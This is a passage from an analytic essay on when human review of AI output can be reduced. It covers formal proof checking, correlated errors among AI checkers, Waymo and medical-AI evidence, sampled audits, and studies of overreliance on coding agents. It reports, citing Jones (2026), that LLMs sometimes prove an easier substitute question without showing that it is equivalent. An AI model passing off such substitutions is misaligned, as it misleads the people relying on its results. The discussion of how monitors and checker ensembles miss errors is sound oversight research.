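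People still had to check what the agents had proved. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes the two main results in a few lines and matches them to versions C and D of the official problem. Version C, for example, is the claim that for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A mathematician can compare this statement with the official wording without reading the agents' messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a result that uses an outside force meets the prize's criteria. The official problem includes a force in versions C and D, which weakens the objection, but Lean could not have settled it.

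According to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the only thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee is that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. AI can introduce a mismatch between statement and intent. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes LLMs that rewrite a question into an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two questions are equivalent.

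The same problem arises in software. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input, because a proof checker cannot supply a missing requirement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that people still have much less to understand when a proof checker checks the proof, because they need to grasp only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, not every line of the proof.

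### Which high-loss work can people specify?

Formal proof already suits some work where mistakes could cause large losses. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, people have used tools such as Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Cook suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out a financial agreement) cannot create a liability above a given amount.

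In software, proof could also leave people with fewer things to review. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people approve short, stable specifications and that machines check each change against them. Suppose a company makes 1,000 AI-written changes a month and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours. If 30 specifications cover all these changes and each takes two hours to review, people would need only 60 hours. Doubling the number of changes would add no human review unless the specifications also changed. But a mistake in one specification could allow the same fault into every change it covers.

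Work in law and medicine is harder to specify in full, but machines can check parts of it. In the Los Angeles debt cases, for example, the plaintiff must sue within four years of the last payment. A program can compare the two dates, but someone has to read the documents and decide whether they establish the date of the last payment. An engineer could prove that an infusion pump never exceeds the dose limit for a patient's recorded weight, but not that a nurse recorded the weight correctly. A discharge note is harder still, because no formal definition captures everything the next doctor needs to know. Naito's argument excludes fields where machines can check correctness, so the case for limiting AI use would apply to less work if people learned to specify more of it.

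### Who checks the checker?

When people cannot specify work formally, the checker would usually be another AI system that can make mistakes. Naito's objection to AI checkers applies here, because a person who approves output based on an unverified checker's result is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. Adding a second AI to check the first would leave the second unverified. The objection is weaker for proof checkers, because they apply fixed rules and other programs can repeat the check. OpenAI, for instance, published instructions for checking its proofs with a separate tool called Comparator.

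An AI checker needs checking too, but people can estimate its error rate from a sample instead of reviewing every verdict. Suppose a clinic's reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen summaries that the checker has passed and find no errors. The clinic can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed summaries contain an error. At ten minutes per summary, the audit takes 50 hours, which fits within the 60 hours of review time in the earlier example. It would still take 50 hours if the clinic produced 400,000 summaries instead of 4,000.

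The clinic needs a larger sample to demonstrate a lower error rate. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries contain an error, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 and find none, which would take 5,000 hours. Random audits are therefore practical for fairly common errors but too time-consuming for rare, catastrophic ones. The clinic could also plant known errors to test the checker, but this would only test it on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

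The audit also depends on how well its reviewers spot errors. If they notice only half of all errors, finding none in 300 summaries shows only that fewer than 2% contain an error. A good checker can make reviewers worse at spotting errors by giving the clinic less reason to maintain their skills, as in Gan and Gan's model. The clinic would also have to repeat the audit whenever the developer updated the checker.

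### When two checkers miss the same errors

Another safeguard is to use a second checker, but its value depends on whether it misses different errors. Suppose one checker misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.5% of errors, or 5 in every 1,000. If the first misses everything that the second misses, both miss 5%, and the first adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between:

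share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that the first and second checkers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies the formula to the two checkers in the example.

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0, unrelated | 5 |
| 0.26, average for models from different families | 22 |
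| 0.36, average for models from the same family | 29 |
| 0.69, the maximum at these miss rates | 50 |

The two middle correlations come from tests by Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 models judge the same claims and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. At a correlation of 0.26, adding the second checker still reduces the number of missed errors from 50, for the better checker alone, to 22. But an organisation that assumed the two checkers' misses were unrelated would expect the pair to miss only 5.

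Choosing models from different families did not reliably help in those tests. With one way of reading the models, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Differences in the models' individual accuracy could outweigh the benefit of the lower correlation between families.

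Adding more AI checkers does not solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of AI judge.

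As models become more capable, their errors may become more correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

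Two checkers may therefore improve much less as a pair than they do individually. If the checkers in the example halved their miss rates to 5% and 2.5%, but the correlation between their misses doubled from 0.26 to 0.52, together they would miss 19 errors in 1,000 instead of 22. The better one alone would miss 25, so the second checker would catch only six more.

A human may be a better second checker than another AI because people tend to make different mistakes from an AI. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. But on most of the other tasks, people were so much less accurate than the AI that their different perspective added little.

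Organisations can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. When two models do this on the same pair, they share an error, so counting these pairs gives a minimum for their shared errors. However, a checker trained to answer consistently will rarely contradict itself, even when it is wrong. To find those errors, someone would still need a sample of cases with known answers.

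## The case for removing human review where AI errs less

Some argue that human review should stop when an AI system is much more accurate than its reviewers. They compare the AI with the people who would otherwise do the work, not with perfection. If it misses fewer cancers or causes fewer crashes than those people do, every case that a limit sends back to them is more likely to end badly. Naito's cap would then lead to avoidable deaths wherever AI is safer, and to more of them as AI improved.

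Evidence that AI alone does better than people alone supports giving the work to AI. Removing human review also requires evidence that AI alone does better than AI with a human reviewer, and that evidence is scarcer.

### Driverless cars

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in American cities. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are approximate, calculated from Waymo's percentages, and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

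| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police records in the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it publishes the data so others can check it.

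The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a separate rate for sober, attentive drivers, who would need less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crash rate to do better than its cars. The benchmark also excludes freeways, which is a more important gap. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The data therefore make a good case for driverless cars on city streets in places with little snow, and a weaker one elsewhere.

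Limiting the use of a safer system allows more serious crashes, and Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how many. When its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. A cap that halved the mileage would allow about 23 more of these crashes a year, if people drove the missing miles themselves. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed an earlier set of nearly 100 million miles and found 91% fewer serious crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) calls this record a compelling case for driverless cars as a public health breakthrough.

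Putting a person back in the car to watch it would not obviously help. The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, whose job was close to the monitoring job Bainbridge called impossible.

### Diagnosis

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced a study in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians had to ask questions and order tests to diagnose simulated cases. This is closer to a doctor's work than the static case descriptions and multiple-choice questions that Nori, Daswani and colleagues criticised in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of experts, which revises its hypotheses as results come in.

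MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The same report cites a criticism by the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, not to generalists working alone. Published puzzles also include few patients with nothing seriously wrong, so they cannot show how often the system would order needless tests for healthy people. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

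Another study in *Science* did use real emergency department cases. OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed physicians on these cases and on a range of other reasoning tasks, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). But The Public's Radio reports that the researchers used only text, while a doctor also sees and hears the patient. epocrates recommends treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

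These results favour AI over an unaided generalist, but they provide little evidence about whether to remove a reviewer. MAI-DxO was still wrong on 17% of the hard cases, which leaves plenty for a good reviewer to catch. The headline comparison doesn't show whether a doctor who solves 36% of such cases could catch many of those errors.

### Replacing one of two mammogram readers

The evidence is better for breast screening, where researchers have run trials on real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a version in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with low and moderate scores, and two read those with the highest. These radiologists could also see what the AI had marked.

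In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening cut the number of readings by 44%. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%.

Some of the extra cancers detected might never have harmed anyone, so a more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that halving the radiologists' work let many additional dangerous cancers through.

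MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, so it supports replacing only the second reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing full replacement. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers on the same patients.

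| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, which supports the case for removing them. But adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, so a human reader was still useful. People also decided which women with suspicious mammograms to call back, even when only the AI had flagged the mammogram. The arrangement in the second row therefore removed human readers from most cases but kept human judgement in the most important ones.

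### When a reviewer adds errors

A radiologist who can only add to a list of suspicious mammograms does limited damage, but a reviewer who can overturn the AI's answers can do more by overturning correct ones.

Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases, a rate of 4%. A reviewer catches 30% of them, or 120, but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,600 correct answers, or 192. The final count is 472 errors, a rate of about 4.7%, so the hospital has paid for review that made the results worse.

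Let w be the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With p and d again standing for the error rate and the detection rate, review reduces the number of errors only if:

p × d > (1 − p) × w

In the example, the reviewer breaks even at w = 0.04 × 0.30 / 0.96, or 1.25%. The table shows how that limit falls as the AI improves.

| AI error rate | Break-even w, reviewer catches 30% of errors | Break-even w, reviewer catches 80% |
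|---|---|---|
| 17% | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 4% | 1.25% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

When the AI errs once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors does net harm if they wrongly overturn more than about one in 1,250 correct answers, and few people are consistent enough to stay below that rate. The first row, however, corresponds to MAI-DxO's error rate on the hard cases, where a reviewer could overturn 6% of the correct diagnoses and still help if they caught 30% of the wrong ones. So AI can be far better than doctors and still benefit from a doctor's review.

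The inequality counts all errors equally. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if the 120 errors it removed were on average more than 1.6 times as harmful as the 192 it added. That may well be the case if the reviewer mostly catches dangerous omissions and mostly adds unnecessary follow-up appointments.

An organisation can also have people review only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. Suppose these are 1,000 of the 10,000 cases and contain half of the AI's 400 errors. If the same reviewer sees only those cases, they catch 60 errors and add 16, so the total falls to 356, compared with 400 for the AI alone. This takes a tenth of the time needed to review every case. It depends on the AI making errors more often when its confidence is low, which held for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker but not for the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues tried.

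### Do people and AI do worse together?

The example uses invented rates. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on real ones. It pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding people tended to lower performance where the AI alone was better and raise it where people alone were better.

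This supports removing review, but it isn't direct evidence about reviewers. In many of the experiments, people made a decision with the AI's advice, whereas a reviewer looks for rare, dangerous mistakes in work that is nearly always sound. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating content than at making decisions, and on average they beat people working alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current models, although a wider gap in ability would probably make the human partner less useful.

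Later results depend heavily on how the work is arranged. Sending uncertain answers to people barely helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but in Jain and colleagues' experiments it clearly reduced errors when people saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. The average therefore doesn't show that people always make a better AI's results worse.

### Test conditions and moving benchmarks

Critics of removing review reply that an AI system may err less than people in a test but more in practice. A test fixes the kind of case, the available information and the software version, and any of these can change afterwards. The problem arises even for Waymo, whose figures come from real roads. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from them.

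This reply limits how far anyone should extend a result, but it is not a reason to prefer human review in general. People also do worse on unfamiliar cases, and reviewers may not realise that the AI is handling one. Permission to work without review should therefore cover only a stated kind of case, such as routine screening mammograms from a particular type of machine, and new kinds should require new evidence.

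Using AI can also change the human performance it is compared with. Suppose a hospital's unaided doctors and its AI would each find at least one adenoma in 28% of colonoscopies. If regular use of the AI reduced the doctors' unaided rate to 22%, roughly the fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported in Poland, the AI would appear to have overtaken them without improving. The Norwegian study found no comparable fall, so this may not be common. Still, the possibility gives organisations a reason to measure the human error rate before they adopt AI, or among people who have not been using it.

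The current rate may be the relevant one for a patient today, because she will be treated by doctors with their present skills. The earlier rate matters for long-term policy, because a hospital that let its doctors' skills fade could choose to restore them.

### Who answers for an unreviewed decision

Naito's premise that liability stays with people or companies would still hold if nobody reviewed individual cases, so it does not imply that somebody has to approve each one. *Flow-by-Flow* itself allows that a company can be accountable, and companies already answer for products that leave the factory without individual inspection.

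When Waymo's cars behaved dangerously, regulators acted against the company, since there was no driver to blame, which avoids Elish's moral crumple zone. A reviewer who has two minutes per summary mainly gives the hospital someone to blame, and removing that reviewer would at least make clear that the hospital chose to rely on the AI.

The arrangement works only if the company can pay and injured people can show what went wrong. A crash leaves evidence, but a patient whose cancer an AI missed may not learn of it for years, if ever, and may not be able to establish whether a doctor would have seen it. Insurance and mandatory record-keeping would help with both problems. Review can't be removed where the law requires a person to make the decision.

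### What if volume triples?

Naito separately replies that in high-loss work people care about the absolute number of serious failures, not the rate. Suppose an agency receives three times as many applications because of AI, and better screening cuts its error rate in half. It then makes 1.5 times as many harmful approvals as before (3 × 0.5). Naito writes that "the system is more dangerous" even though each review is more accurate.

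The arithmetic is right, but whether the world is more dangerous depends on what would have happened to the added cases without AI. Suppose an organisation used to handle 1,000 cases with an error rate of 2%, and now handles 3,000 with a rate of 1%. Failures rise from 20 to 30. The table compares those 30 failures with the number there would have been across all 3,000 cases without AI, under three assumptions about the 2,000 added cases.

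| The 2,000 added cases without AI | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People would have handled them, with the usual 2% error rate | 60 | 30 |
| Nobody would have handled them, and 5% would have come to similar harm | 120 | 30 |
| They would not have existed | 20 | 30 |

AI reduces the total as long as more than 0.5% of the added cases would have ended in similar harm without it. A person who takes a driverless taxi instead of driving belongs in the first row. Patients who get a diagnosis where no doctor was available belong in the second, and mass-produced lawsuits in the third. Naito's example of applications to an agency is closest to the third row, the least favourable to AI. Even in that row, the ten additional failures have to be weighed against any good the 2,000 additional cases do.

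Driverless cars would pass a stricter test, which is whether total injury crashes stay below their present number even as people travel more. If they replaced all human driving in Waymo's cities and kept the injury-crash rate the company reports, total mileage could grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to that number.

Comparing totals does leave out who gets hurt. If cheap driverless rides lead to trips that nobody would otherwise have taken, the passengers benefit, but pedestrians bear part of the risk. Absolute numbers also matter when failures make each other worse, as they might if many hospitals had to recall patients in the same week. In those cases Naito's reply has some merit even if AI errs less per case.

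### Monitoring without reviewing every case

An organisation that removed case-by-case review would need other ways to discover that its AI had got worse. The most basic is a sampled audit, in which experts answer a random selection of cases without seeing the AI's answers, so that those answers can't influence them. The two sets of answers are then compared, and another expert can settle disagreements, since the auditors make mistakes too.

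The organisation should decide beforehand what audit result would make it suspend the AI. Suppose the AI normally errs in 2% of cases, and the organisation audits 400 cases a month and suspends the AI if it finds 15 or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the organisation would find about eight errors a month and suspend the AI needlessly about once every five years. If the error rate doubled, the chance of suspending the AI would be nearly two in three in the first month and about 87% within two months.

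An audit takes the same effort at any volume, but at higher volumes more errors build up before anyone reacts. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, each month of delay adds 200 errors at 10,000 cases a month and 20,000 at a million. Growing volume is therefore a reason to audit more often, even when a monthly sample would be large enough statistically.

An average can also hide a rare but severe fault, and software repeats that fault in every copy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Human drivers make these mistakes too, but not all for the same reason. However, one software update can correct the whole fleet, if it works.

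Incident reports can reveal faults of this kind. US rules require operators of driverless cars to report even minor collisions, which is far more than human drivers report. But a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the crash data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, first investigated Waymo over school buses in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a car doing this.

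Waymo said it had corrected the software in every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the correction was inadequate, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Even so, the regulator took nearly a year to begin a formal check on the repair. A system that works without reviewers needs a quicker check, such as test cases that an update must pass before release and a count of the same incident afterwards.

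Rules for withdrawal should also specify how much of the work must stop. California banned Waymo only from freeways, where the problems had occurred. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic, Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo noted that nobody was hurt in the construction zone. It kept operating on city streets, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it also took its cars off freeways in its other markets. The California restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

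Nobody can yet tell whether that order saves lives or leads to more deaths, because Waymo's published comparison has no human benchmark for freeways. If the cars were much safer than human drivers on freeways outside construction zones, a ban would leave passengers with a more dangerous way to travel. A regulator that had required such a benchmark before allowing freeway service could have compared the two risks, or closed only the construction zones.

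Driverless cars were at least easy to withdraw in California, because passengers could go back to human drivers the same day. If a screening programme had dismissed its radiologists, nobody could take over when its AI was withdrawn. A programme that removed human review would therefore have to keep enough radiologists employed and in practice to read the most urgent mammograms, and include their salaries when it calculated how much the AI saved.

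## Do people rely more on AI as it improves?

A hospital that plans for its AI's failures also has to predict how its staff will behave while the AI works well. Naito expects people to check AI less carefully as it improves, and much of the case for limiting its use depends on that prediction. But "relying more" can mean delegating more work to AI, checking each output less, or checking less than the AI's reliability warrants. Only the last is overreliance.

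If people check an AI's work less as it improves, that alone does not show that they rely on it too much. Suppose checking a document costs $4 in reviewer time and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $200. If 5% of documents contain an error, each check prevents an average loss of $8 and is worth doing. If the AI improves until only 1% of documents contain an error, each check prevents an average loss of $1.60, which is less than it costs, so it is reasonable to stop checking. But if a missed error costs $2,000, each check at the 1% error rate still prevents an average loss of $16, and stopping would be overreliance.

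Researchers also disagree about what good reliance is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that people who always follow a very accurate AI may get good results but are merely complying, because appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong. This standard is stricter than weighing the benefit of each check against the effort it takes, which allows people to skip checks that aren't worth their time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that a test has to count how often reviewers leave correct output alone as well as how often they catch errors, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

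Counting how often people accept wrong answers can also mislead. When Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's wrong answers, the participants adopted one more often than not. But seeing the answers did not lower their accuracy, so many would probably have been wrong anyway.

### Experiments that vary the AI's quality

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before generative AI. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system during a simulated flight. They caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, which suggests that steady performance makes people complacent. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias even among trained experts in aviation, medicine and process control.

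In the experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. Their reduced effort outweighed the benefit of better advice, so they over-relied on the AI by any of these definitions. The study predates current AI models, though, and recruiters may behave differently with a system that makes far fewer errors.

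More recent experiments have found weaker effects. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people would pay to use a tool that draws diagrams. The 577 American participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

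The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. At least in this experiment, people did not seem to mind the "jagged" performance of AI.

Bids rose much less than the improvement in the tool's reliability would justify. If participants expected the tool to keep performing as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth $0.25 to those who had seen five errors and $0.45 to those who had seen one. The bids differed by only about $0.06, rather than $0.20. This benchmark is rough because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could. Still, the results suggest that delegation can increase with reliability, but by less than the improvement justifies. The experiment did not test checking, since participants saw none of the new diagrams until the end.

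### A quiz with AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied delegation and checking in quiz tournaments. The 23 human players had years of competitive experience, and the 16 AI agents they could choose as teammates were between 30% and 80% accurate. In one type of question, an AI could answer on its own unless its team had muted it. Teams muted an AI less often when it had recently performed well, so delegation did follow reliability. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions.

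In the other type of question, the team gave its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then chose a final answer. Teams answered 42.8% of these questions correctly before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. They missed good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one, and abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

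A more worrying result within that average is that teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve, which would make two AIs agree on a wrong answer more often.

The teams also learned to use AI better. When the two AIs disagreed, teams went from choosing the right one 27% of the time to 75% during the tournament. But quiz players soon find out which AI was right, while a doctor who approves a faulty discharge note may never learn of the mistake. Each session lasted about two hours, and Gor and colleagues note that over longer periods people could become overconfident in AI or get better at judging it.

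Some evidence suggests that people become overconfident after longer exposure to AI. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research linking AI aids that gave direct answers to greater reliance over time. When the aids later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was or whether a more reliable aid would have made it larger.

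### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

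Anthropic infers that experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, though an interruption is not always a check. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been keener to delegate from the start, so the comparison may overstate how much experience changes people.

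People may also rely more on an agent because they have gained experience with it, rather than because it has improved. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that more capable models contributed to this growth, along with users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product.

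Anthropic's own staff provide a closer comparison. From August to December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Since results improved as people intervened less, much of that reduction was probably warranted.

People do not seem to supervise agents more closely when the work is harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and some customers may check the finished work in ways that Anthropic cannot see.

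People can delegate more to AI without becoming careless. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. Yet 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise were verified successes, compared with 15% of novices' sessions. Part of this difference may come from the method, because an AI model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

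### What approval rates cannot show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Users could have grown more complacent, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Users had also changed which requests they saw. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

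Even a stable approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people check. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A careful user rejects those five and 25 others that would waste time, while a careless user rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all five dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

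In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The test shows that approval was often a formality. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files the command might delete. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default in a product it sells. More importantly for this question, the testers' performance fell within a session although the agent had not improved, so repeated requests can make people less attentive even if the agent's reliability stays the same.

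Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be more likely to need changes, but they also give users a decision they can understand and care about. This difference supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to ask people to make fewer decisions and think more about each.

Incident counts have a similar weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues used LLMs to classify 1,339 incidents in a public database and found that the number involving overreliance rose as AI use spread. But overreliance accounted for a roughly steady share of all incidents over the decade, so the increase does not show that the average user became less careful.

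### When overrating a better AI reduces output

Qi and Wang explain mathematically how a better AI can lead to worse results. In their model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time checking and correcting the result. The chance that the project succeeds is:

P = 1 − e^(−αs − t)

Here s is the scale of the AI, α is how effectively scale translates into success at this type of work, and t is the worker's checking time. If the worker has C hours in total and each project takes t₀ hours to set up, the number of successful projects is:

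R = C × P / (t + t₀)

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses t to maximise R. They know which model the firm uses, and therefore s, but may misjudge α. A worker who overrates the AI checks too little, and one who underrates it checks too much.

The example worker has a 40-hour week and spends one hour setting up each project. In this model, an hour of checking gives the worker a 63% chance of correcting a failed attempt. The table shows how many projects succeed each week if the worker judges the AI correctly, believes α is three times its real value, or expects no help from the AI.

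| AI's success rate on its own | Judged correctly | Overrated threefold | Expected to be useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| 21% | 14.3 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| 32% | 15.7 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| 90% | 36.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 |

Without AI, the worker spends a little over two hours on each project and completes 12.7 successfully. When the AI succeeds 21% of the time, the worker who overrates it believes it succeeds 51% of the time, so checking seems less worthwhile than starting another project. This worker attempts 40 projects without checking any, and only 8.4 succeed. A worker who judged the same AI correctly would complete 14.3 successfully.

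In this example, overrating the AI stops doing harm once the AI succeeds half the time, because a worker who wants as many successes as possible then has no reason to check. As the AI improves, underrating it and so relying on it too little eventually becomes the worse mistake. At a 90% success rate, a worker who expects no help from the AI completes half as many projects as one who judges it correctly.

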